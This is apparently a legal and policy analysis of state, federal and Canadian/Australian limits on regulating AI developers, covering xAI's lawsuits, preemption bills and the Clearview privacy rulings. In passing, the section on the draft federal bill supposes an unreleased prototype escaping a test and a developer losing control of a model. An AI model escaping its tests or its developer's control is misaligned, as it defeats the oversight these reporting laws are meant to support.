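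The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026, as part of a campaign President Trump had ordered in December against state AI laws. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's equal protection argument that, to prevent unequal outcomes between groups, developers would have to consider race, sex and religion when building their models. A ruling on that argument would have limited what any state could require, but it would not have settled whether New York could regulate work done in Seattle.

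Enforcement of Colorado's law stopped that April, before its effective date of June 30. Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Courts normally have no reason to decide whether a repealed law was valid.

xAI got most of what it wanted without a judgment, but the repeal is poor evidence that its territorial argument was right. Colorado's leaders had been unhappy with the law from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with "reservations", partly because he feared a patchwork of state rules, and a year later he asked legislators to delay it. Attorney General Phil Weiser, whom xAI sued, had himself called it "really problematic". A state more committed to its law might have fought on.

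### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The law regulates the finished product, so developers may train and test their models however they like, provided that users can't make the forbidden images.

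*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. This supports the view that a developer can follow one state's rule about outputs without giving users elsewhere the same version. Kevin Frazier's complaint that one state's law changes the model for the whole country is therefore much weaker here.

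xAI nevertheless sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories: that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful speech. xAI does not appear to have argued that Minnesota was regulating conduct elsewhere.

It is surprising at first that xAI left the territorial argument out in Minnesota, because the precedents there were much better than the poor ones in Colorado, where it did raise the argument. The Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, had ruled against the same attorney general, Keith Ellison, on territorial grounds in the drug-price case.

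The difference between the two laws is the most likely explanation. Colorado's law required developers to take care while building their systems, and xAI built its systems in California. Minnesota's law covers images that a company lets users create, so a company can at least comply where those users are. Free speech was also a more promising argument, since courts are usually suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content.

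Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, denying xAI a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm. The law had been enacted on May 7, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. The judge also found that the public interest favored Minnesota "steeply". According to AI Challenge Watch, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so his ruling does not settle any question about speech.

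The Justice Department had a smaller role in this case. On August 18 it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department argued Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part is broader than the federal one. The department said Minnesota's law would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

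According to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, the department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry, though it did not expressly ask for an injunction. That is an objection to the number of different rules a company must follow. It would apply even if every state regulated only what happened within its borders, so it is not really about territory.

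xAI appealed on the day it lost, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI would probably win on free speech, or they may have disagreed with Judge Frank about the harm of waiting. Other courts can't learn much from it either way.

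The Minnesota case shows a problem with having states regulate products and leaving development to Congress. A rule about what a model may produce is easier to defend on territorial grounds, but it is more likely to restrict speech. A rule that Halyard must secure its model weights is easier to defend on speech grounds, because guarding a computer file is not speech, but harder to defend on territorial grounds, because the guarding takes place in another state. A state that replaces process rules with product rules may therefore still lose in court, on speech grounds instead of territorial ones.

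### Why the frontier laws have no known challenger

No lawsuit against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act was publicly known by early December 2026. This is partly because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027. But xAI sued Colorado over its AI law almost 12 weeks before the law was due to take effect, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

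Delay can also weaken a developer's case. New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE in March. If a developer waited until late December to ask a judge to block it, New York would cite Judge Frank's reasoning that a company in real danger would have acted sooner. The Eighth Circuit's later order makes that reasoning less persuasive, but a developer could not count on other courts to be as lenient.

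Cost is probably a better explanation, since the frontier laws add little to what the major developers were already doing. A company that asked a court to strike down an incident-reporting law soon after the Hugging Face hack would also attract bad publicity, and it would save fairly little if it won.

Most large American developers have their headquarters in California, so they would struggle to argue that SB 53 regulates them from too far away. They could make that argument against New York or Illinois, but New York's law covers only models with a link to the state, and California already requires much of what it requires. Illinois's audits are a more likely target because they are a new expense and do not begin until 2028.

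The companies with the strongest territorial objections may also find it hardest to get a ruling. A federal court hears a challenge to a law before anyone has enforced it only if the company faces a credible threat of enforcement. Illinois, for example, would be unlikely to enforce its law against Halyard, which does no business there. If the state promised not to, a judge might dismiss the case without deciding how far the statute reaches.

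A developer that does business in the state can also wait to challenge the law until the state tries to enforce it. If New York's attorney general accused Halyard of breaking RAISE, Halyard could then argue that the law cannot apply to its work in Seattle. Waiting is risky for a company that plans to ignore the law, but much safer for one that plans to comply anyway.

xAI remains the most plausible challenger, since it has sued three states in less than a year and its parent company lists the California and New York laws as business risks. Its record suggests that it would lead with free speech. A territorial claim against New York would be worth adding, because xAI develops its models elsewhere. It would give a court the question that Colorado's repeal left unanswered.

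### A lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, written by an earlier plaintiff, similarly objected to the company's "breakneck AI development and deployment". xAI, by contrast, asked courts to remove restrictions on developers.

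How far a court order to stop training more capable models could reach depends on whether it rests on state or federal law and on the court's connection to each company. Federal law can govern the whole country, so an order based on it would avoid most of the territorial problem. The problem would be harder under state law, for example if a California court found that such training was a public nuisance or an unfair business practice under California law and ordered the companies to stop.

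A court order binds a company wherever it acts, so the location of the chips would not by itself defeat the order. A company that ignores the order can face fines for contempt. In *Massie v. Watts* (1810), the Supreme Court let a court in Kentucky order a man to transfer land in Ohio. If OpenAI were subject to a valid order in California, it could not avoid the order by moving a training run from one Texas data center to another.

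However, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Shutts*, a California court can have power over a company without California law governing everything the company does. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Court treated a state's damages award as an exercise of state power, like a statute. A state therefore can't avoid the constitutional limits by having a judge make the rule.

California would have a fairly good case for applying its law to a developer with headquarters in the state, because executives there decide whether to begin a training run and engineers there control it. The companies would reply that the training happens elsewhere and affects everyone in the country. A complete halt to training would also burden interstate commerce far more than a duty to publish documents, so the state would need strong evidence of danger to justify it.

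Halyard, which is based elsewhere, would have much better defenses in a California court. Its subscriptions in Los Angeles might support an order about the model those customers use, but hardly an order to stop training a different model in Texas.

Florida's case against OpenAI shows how closely a state may need to tie its claims against an out-of-state developer to local sales. To establish the court's power over the OpenAI companies, the Florida Attorney General's Office pleaded that they build and distribute products used in Florida and manage ChatGPT subscriptions there. Because those allegations concern ChatGPT as Floridians use it, they would be a weak basis for an order about a prototype that no Floridian had used.

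The advocacy groups would face other obstacles before a judge reached any of this. Private plaintiffs usually have to show a harm of their own, beyond a danger everyone shares. Courts are also reluctant to forbid a whole line of business because of harm that may happen later. An order would not bind developers outside the lawsuit, so the groups would have to explain how stopping five companies would remove the danger.

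A judge who accepted the groups' evidence could choose a narrower remedy, such as barring the companies from offering new models to Californians until they had carried out particular tests. That order would be much easier to defend on territorial grounds, but it would let the companies keep training in Texas and using the results internally, which is what the groups asked the court to stop.

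## How the President and Congress have tried to reserve AI development to federal law

Congress could settle most of the uncertainty about Halyard with one statute. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets Congress preempt state law, so it could bar New York from regulating Halyard's work in Seattle, and no court would have to apply *Ross* or *Pike*. Congress could also authorize states to regulate developers elsewhere, although courts would expect it to do so in unmistakably clear terms. In *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a state tax that discriminated against out-of-state insurers because Congress had authorized such taxes.

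A president acting alone can't reserve AI development to federal law. An executive order tells federal officials what to do, and any power it has over other people must come from a statute or the Constitution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow President George W. Bush's directive that state courts comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Federal agencies can override state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them.

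### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Under the Senate's version, states that accepted certain funds from a $42 billion broadband program could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

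The moratorium would have covered state rules on both the development and the use of AI, such as a rule about testing models before release or one about chatbots that pose as therapists. It would have exempted general laws and laws that made AI easier to build or deploy, but it would not have replaced the state duties with federal ones.

Some critics also thought the moratorium was unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot directly forbid state legislatures from passing laws. But Congress can give companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines, so careful drafting could probably have solved this problem.

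Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband funds not needed for building networks.

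Neither measure invalidates a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge to strike the law down, and a state that loses broadband money can keep its law. States could also challenge the funding condition, because Congress created the program and the Senate had rejected a similar condition five months earlier.

The Yale article, written about a leaked draft of the order, argues that courts should refuse to hear many of the task force's possible lawsuits. Companies normally bring dormant Commerce Clause cases because a state law costs them money, and the federal executive has rarely, if ever, brought one. If the Justice Department could use the doctrine to attack any state law the president disliked, the president could get from judges what Congress had refused to enact. This is a good reason to keep the department from suing on its own, but xAI or Halyard could still make the same claim.

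New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### The White House framework and the FTC's proposal

On March 20, 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House considered inherently interstate and closely tied to foreign policy and national security. The document was only a request, which implies that the president did not already have the power to displace state laws on development.

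The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." EPIC has opposed each of the administration's attempts to displace state law without a statute.

In the next attempt, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC claims in the statement that federal regulation "impliedly" preempts laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Sequeira pointed out that Colorado had replaced the act by then.

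EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it has some, a policy statement is much weaker than a regulation, since it announces how the agency reads the law and a court can disagree. The theory also fits the frontier laws poorly, because a company deceives no one by publishing an accurate safety framework or reporting a real incident.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

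On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first serious bipartisan attempt to combine preemption with federal duties. Section 121 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

The draft defines development as whatever a developer does or directs "with respect to an artificial intelligence model prior to its deployment", such as setting training goals, changing a model's weights, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release (quoted in Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

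According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would preserve state laws of general applicability, common law remedies, and state laws on the use or deployment of AI. California could therefore still pursue a public nuisance case like the one it brought against OpenAI, but it would lose most of its power to impose requirements on developers before any harm occurred.

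No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no close precedent for it. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the phrase is fairly narrow but doubts that a court would limit it to the three frontier statutes. Several of the duties in those statutes are hard to classify.

The draft federal law would probably preempt New York's *framework publication* requirement. A safety framework mainly describes how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, and the draft defines those activities as development. New York could reply that it regulates a public document and not the testing, but that argument is harder to make about the duty to follow the framework.

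Redrafting New York's law to ban the sale of any model whose developer has no framework would help the state under *Ross*, but it would help much less against a preemption statute. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that California could not avoid preemption by writing a slaughterhouse rule as a ban on sales. New York would have a somewhat better argument than California did, because section 121 expressly exempts laws on how companies offer AI products.

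*Incident reporting* can concern a model before or after deployment. A state probably couldn't require a report that a prototype has escaped a test, since that happens before deployment. On the text alone, it probably could require a report that a customer has used a released model in a cyberattack. California's single reporting rule would then survive for some incidents and not for others. The sponsors seem to have wanted to avoid this split, since their draft has its own reporting duty and lets state attorneys general receive the reports.

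The sponsors read the draft broadly enough to preempt training-data disclosure laws. Trahan's office said it would preempt California's AB 2013, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, even though that law doesn't restrict what data a developer uses. On that view, requiring a company to describe its development counts as regulating development, even if the duty begins at release. The summary of the draft lists no equivalent federal duty. The closest provision is a pilot program to design a template for documenting models and their data.

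*Whistleblower protection* has a better chance of surviving. A state's general ban on retaliating against whistleblowers applies to every employer, so the draft would not preempt it. SB 53's protections cover only frontier developers' employees, but they regulate how a company treats its staff rather than its work on a model. But Trahan's office listed whistleblower protection among the standards that "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level."

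The federal replacement would have been weaker, protecting employees who report a violation of federal AI law but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock considers the second kind of report crucial because a company could legally create a national security risk. He adds that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix this.

Whether states could regulate *internal use* depends on what "deployment" means. If it means only giving a model to outsiders, Halyard's unreleased prototype is still in development, however heavily its staff use it, and a state could not specifically regulate that use. But the sponsors' summary refers to "both internal and external deployment decisions". If internal use is a form of deployment, the exception for laws on deployment might let states regulate it.

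The same uncertainty extends to rules about finished products. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that a law on how companies offer chatbots would survive more easily than one that requires changes to training or design before release. Minnesota's ban on fake nudes is written as a rule about what users can do, but a developer may need to fine-tune its model to comply. A court would probably uphold the ban if it looked only at the wording, but might not if it considered the work needed to comply.

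### The narrower bill of July

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill containing only the frontier part of their draft. Section 9 of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors and has no three-year expiry. The bill does not try to define development for purposes of preemption.

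The table compares what would happen to state duties under the two texts. Several entries are predictions about how a court would read them.

| State duty | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably falls | Falls |
| Report safety incidents | Falls for unreleased models, may survive for released ones | Falls |
| Disclose training data | Falls according to Trahan's office, though the text is less clear | Survives unless the disclosure concerns catastrophic risk |
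| Protect whistleblowers | General laws survive, frontier laws may not | Probably survives |
| Report on risks from internal use | Probably falls, unless internal use is deployment | Falls |

The word "new" could leave doubt about whether the bill covers state laws already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says section 9 is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests it covers existing ones. But California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they were in force before Congress acted. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three statutes.

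Section 9 also has a stranger gap, because its three areas cover disclosure, auditing and reporting but not the safety work itself. As written, the bill would stop New York from requiring Halyard to publish a framework, but it would not clearly stop the state from banning certain training data, which would cost Halyard far more. A court might find that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole. If it didn't, Halyard could still challenge the ban under *Pike*.

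Congress can reach developers more easily than a state can. The bill covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so Halyard's connections to particular states would not matter. The commerce secretary could suspend Halyard's development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if Halyard had never sold it. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

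### The national security argument without a statute

Some opponents of state regulation think frontier development is already a federal matter, even if Congress does nothing. They argue that a model able to find dangerous software flaws or help build a weapon affects national defense and rivalry with other powers. The Constitution gives defense and foreign relations to the national government, so on this view a state should not decide how companies develop such models.

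Events in 2026 strengthened the first part of this argument by showing that the federal government has expertise and powers no state can match. Bullock describes how the unprecedented hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's attitude to AI safety. The White House set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models before release. On June 12 the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

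Getting from there to invalidating state laws is legally harder. The best precedent for doing so is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors with unpaid claims. The Supreme Court struck down the law, five to four. Halyard could point out that this was also a disclosure law, and that it reached a company's conduct elsewhere because the company did business in California.

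However, the insurance law conflicted with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries to settle such claims. No similar agreement governs what AI developers must publish. The state frontier laws also treat foreign and American companies alike, and they don't try to influence another country's government. If the United States signed an agreement setting different rules for disclosing AI risks, developers would have a much stronger argument under *Garamendi*.

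Frazier proposes a broader rule in his "obstruction doctrine", published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Under it, courts would strike down state laws that block access to the national market, divide a subject that needs one national rule, or interfere with a sustained federal effort. Frazier draws these ideas from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because other services already existed. The Supreme Court ruled for the man, partly because the state was suppressing competition and partly because federal money had helped build the highway.

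The most important part of the doctrine for AI concerns national uniformity. It relies on *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train. Congress had considered the subject and passed nothing, but the Court still thought that train lengths needed a single national rule. Frazier says that frontier AI needs one too.

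Because *Buck* was a dormant Commerce Clause case, Frazier's doctrine may have the weaknesses that *Ross* exposed. Frazier responds that *Ross* cast doubt on weighing moral benefits against economic costs, but not on the principles of market access and uniformity. This is partly right, since the justices did not overrule the train case, and four of them rejected the idea that its reasoning applies only to transportation.

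But the frontier laws differ considerably from Arizona's limit on train length, which forced railroads to break up long trains at the border or run short ones well beyond it. Halyard can satisfy both California and New York with one safety framework. Frazier writes that a developer cannot train models to meet several states' demands at once, but none of these statutes prescribes how to train a model.

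The other two parts of the doctrine have similar problems. After *Ross*, a condition on access to a state's market is not automatically an obstruction. It is also unclear which federal effort the frontier laws obstruct, since reporting incidents to California does not prevent the National Security Agency from testing a model. Frazier acknowledges that each part of the doctrine rests on only a handful of cases and needs more support.

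Frazier also accepts that striking down a state law under his doctrine might leave no rule at all, and says the Constitution tolerates this. The national security argument therefore gives Congress a good reason to act, but it is a weak reason to think the Constitution already forbids states from requiring reports on dangers to their own residents.

### The case against preemption without an equal federal standard

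Many defenders of state laws would accept federal rules on frontier development, but they object to replacing state rules with weaker ones or with none. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.

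Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. He would support a law that replaced the states' rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal ones and left other state laws alone.

Federal duties could be better than the state ones. Bullock notes that xAI has complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for these frameworks. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, so Bullock fears the auditors will compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones.

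Those advantages depend on an agency willing to use its powers. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Both proposals would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, which offers some protection if federal officials fail to enforce them. But if the Commerce Department wrote weak standards, state attorneys general could not enforce anything stricter.

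The July bill gives large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework, but its bar on state laws takes effect immediately. Unless the word "new" leaves existing statutes in force, Halyard could go for months with no legal duty to have a framework. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

Supporters of preemption answer that a national market needs one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This is a fair argument for uniform rules, but it poorly supports the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without setting any national ones.

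### Where legislation stands after the elections

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state regulation of AI development. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. President Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies when the House draft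 bill came out in June.

The leading bill is also changing. On November 19 Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. This addresses Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft, but an Illinois audit is harder to compare with a federal audit that covers different questions.

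A federal floor would not necessarily settle how far New York's law reaches, either. If Congress merely declined to preempt stricter state laws, Halyard could still argue that the Constitution prevents New York from applying such a law to its work in Seattle. Congress would have to say clearly that states may regulate developers in other states to remove that argument.

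## How Canada and Australia limit provincial and state laws

No Canadian province or Australian state appears to have a frontier-model statute like California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If one passed such a law, courts there would apply different tests from those used in the United States. The text of Canada's constitution limits provincial laws to matters in the province. Australian states also need a connection to what they regulate, but a slight one is enough. Neither country lets a company defeat an evenhanded law just by showing that the law's burden on trade outweighs its local benefits, as the United States does under *Pike*.

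### What "in the province" means in Canada

Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 lets the provinces legislate on a list of subjects, including "Property and Civil Rights in the Province". That phrase covers most regulation of business, but the words "in the Province" keep a province from legislating about property and rights elsewhere. The federal Parliament can regulate conduct abroad if it does so clearly.

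A Canadian court first decides a law's main purpose, which lawyers call its "pith and substance". In *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), cigarette companies challenged a statute that let the province sue them for the cost of treating smokers, objecting that it covered wrongs committed outside British Columbia. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the law's main purpose was to recover what the province had spent on health care for its own people, so it mattered little where the companies had committed the wrongs.

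The same test can defeat a law that seems purely local. Newfoundland passed a statute taking back water rights from a hydroelectric plant within the province. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck it down because its real aim was to end a Quebec utility's contract to buy the plant's power.

A valid provincial law may still not apply to a particular person or company outside the province. In *Unifund v. ICBC* (2003), a truck hit an Ontario couple's car in British Columbia. Their Ontario insurer paid them benefits, then relied on an Ontario statute to demand the money from ICBC, British Columbia's public insurer, which insured the truck. The Supreme Court of Canada held, four to three, that the statute did not apply because ICBC sold nothing in Ontario, the accident happened elsewhere, and the truck had never been in Ontario.

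*Unifund* requires a "real and substantial connection", which depends on the relationship among the province, the subject of the law and the outsider. The province's connection does not have to be the strongest, but applying the law must be fair to the outsider and respect other governments' authority. In *Sharp v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2023), the Supreme Court let Quebec's securities regulator pursue a man who said he had traded shares only outside Quebec. The court did so because he was allegedly part of a fraud with important links to the province.

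### The orders against Clearview

The closest Canadian precedents for AI developers concern Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police. Its software copies faces from public websites and turns each one into a set of measurements. A client can then upload a photograph and find other pictures of the same person. Clearview had 30 billion images by 2023.

The privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began investigating in early 2020, and Clearview left the Canadian market that July. In 2021 they concluded that it had broken privacy law by collecting people's images without consent. British Columbia's commissioner then issued an order with three parts, which the province's Court of Appeal set out in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026):

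- Clearview could not offer the service to clients in British Columbia.
- It had to make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial measurements of people in the province without their consent.
- It had to make "best efforts" to delete those it already held.

Alberta's commissioner made a similar order for Albertans. The ban on offering the service works like a sale rule. The other two parts are process rules, because they control how an American company builds its database, possibly using only machines outside Canada.

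Clearview argued that British Columbia had no power over it because it no longer did business in the province and nobody had shown that its servers, or the servers it copied from, were there. It called its collection of British Columbians' images "incidental" to a worldwide operation. It also warned that the province's reasoning would apply to any company that copied even one photograph of a British Columbian, and that companies would face competing rules from many governments.

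### How the Canadian courts ruled

The British Columbia trial court rejected these arguments in December 2024. The judge saw nothing unfair in applying the law to a company that had chosen to market its product to local police and to copy local people's images.

The Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in February 2026. It held that marketing the service in British Columbia, even through free trials, was enough of a connection for the period before July 2020. Clearview's leaving did not prevent an order about that period.

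It was harder to decide whBritish Columbia could regulate what Clearview did after leaving the province. Justice Iyer relied on the company's own description of its business. Clearview needed images of faces from all over the world and said it could not exclude British Columbia, so its access to the province was essential rather than incidental. The court also gave weight to privacy, which Canadian law treats as almost a constitutional right. It did not decide whether copying a single photograph would be enough for the province to regulate a company, because Clearview was collecting images systematically and selling access to them.

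Alberta's trial court reached the same result in 2025 and described provincial power more broadly. *Internet jurisdiction in Clearview AI case analysis* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the court's ruling that offering a product to a province's residents creates a "sufficient connection". The judge added that once Alberta has authority over a company, the province's commissioner can also regulate what it does with Albertans' information outside the province.

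Sookman thinks this goes too far because none of the cases the judge cited let a province regulate conduct with no connection to the province. That is a fair reading of the cases, but the information was about people in Alberta, which is a connection. The judge recognized that an order about people living elsewhere might be a problem.

On December 4, 2026, Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld the trial court's decision. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court relied on Clearview's earlier sales in the province and on the design of its business, which could not avoid collecting Albertans' images.

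In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal from the British Columbia ruling. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision in early June.

Clearview had more success with arguments about free expression than with arguments about territory, as some companies have had in American courts. WeirFoulds' *Breaking boundaries* reports that the judge in the 2025 Alberta case found parts of the province's privacy law unconstitutional on free expression grounds. The judge still upheld the order against Clearview.

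### What Clearview said it could not do

Clearview said it had already stopped serving Canadian clients but could not stop collecting Canadians' images or delete the ones it had. Yet in a lawsuit in Illinois, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting images of that state's residents and to keep clients from searching the ones it held. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do something similar in the province, but did not explain why.

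The Court of Appeal treated Clearview's inability to exclude the province as evidence of a strong connection to it. The court also upheld the "best efforts" wording, partly because Clearview had not explained why the Illinois measures would not work. Under that wording, it is up to Clearview to show the commissioner what it can do.

An AI developer that relied on Kevin Frazier's argument about indivisible models could face the same difficulty. In Canada, a developer that said it could not exclude a province's residents from its training data might strengthen the province's case.

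### Halyard in British Columbia

Suppose Halyard, the fictional Seattle developer, sells access to its model in British Columbia but has no staff or machines there. The province passes a law under which large developers must publish and follow a safety framework if they offer frontier models to its residents.

Under *Imperial Tobacco*, the province would argue that the law's main purpose is to protect British Columbians from a dangerous product. Where Halyard did its testing would then matter no more than where the tobacco companies committed their wrongdoing. A law whose stated aim was to make AI development safer around the world would be much easier to challenge.

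Halyard might argue instead that the law is really about international trade or national security, which are matters for the federal Parliament. The Supreme Court struck down a Manitoba egg-marketing scheme in 1971 because it was aimed at trade between provinces. But that scheme restricted eggs from elsewhere to benefit local farmers, whereas a framework law would treat a developer in Vancouver the same as one in Seattle.

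The province should also meet the *Unifund* test easily, because Halyard has paying customers in British Columbia and Clearview's free trials were enough. The duty to publish a framework would very probably apply, and so would the duty to follow it for the model on sale. Although that work takes place in Seattle, *Sharp* allows a province to regulate conduct outside its borders that forms part of an activity linked to the province.

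The province would have more trouble regulating a prototype that only Halyard's employees use. The Alberta trial judge's broad statement concerned a company's handling of Albertans' information, and no British Columbian has anything to do with the prototype. The province could argue that the prototype might escape and cause harm in British Columbia, but an older case makes that argument risky. In *Interprovincial Co-operatives v. The Queen* (1976), Manitoba tried to make chemical plants in Saskatchewan and Ontario pay for mercury that had flowed into its waters and damaged its fisheries, even if the other provinces had permitted the discharge. The Supreme Court ruled against Manitoba, four to three. *Imperial Tobacco* and *Sharp* give provinces more room, but British Columbia would be relying on harm that might never happen, while Manitoba's fish were already contaminated.

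The Clearview rulings give provinces a way to regulate one part of training even without a sale. If Halyard's software systematically copies British Columbians' personal information from the web, the province can argue that its privacy law applies to that collection. In *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Scassa connects the 2025 Alberta ruling to an investigation of OpenAI by Canadian privacy commissioners. Halyard could answer that Clearview's whole product was information about identifiable people, while a language model is not a searchable file on anyone. Even if the province won, its interest in privacy would not justify requiring Halyard to test its model for biological weapons risks.

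### Australia's weaker requirement

Australian state parliaments can make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of their state. In *Union Steamship v. King* (1988), a sailor claimed compensation under a New South Wales statute for hearing loss from his work on a ship. The employer argued that the state could not regulate employment at sea. The High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously held that the ship's registration in New South Wales was a sufficient connection. It endorsed an earlier judge's view that even a "remote and general connexion" between the state and the subject of a law is enough.

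The court has continued to read state power broadly. In *Mobil Oil v. Victoria* (2002), it upheld a Victorian law under which class actions could bind people in other states who had never chosen to join them. The dispute was over contaminated aircraft fuel that Mobil had sold around the country.

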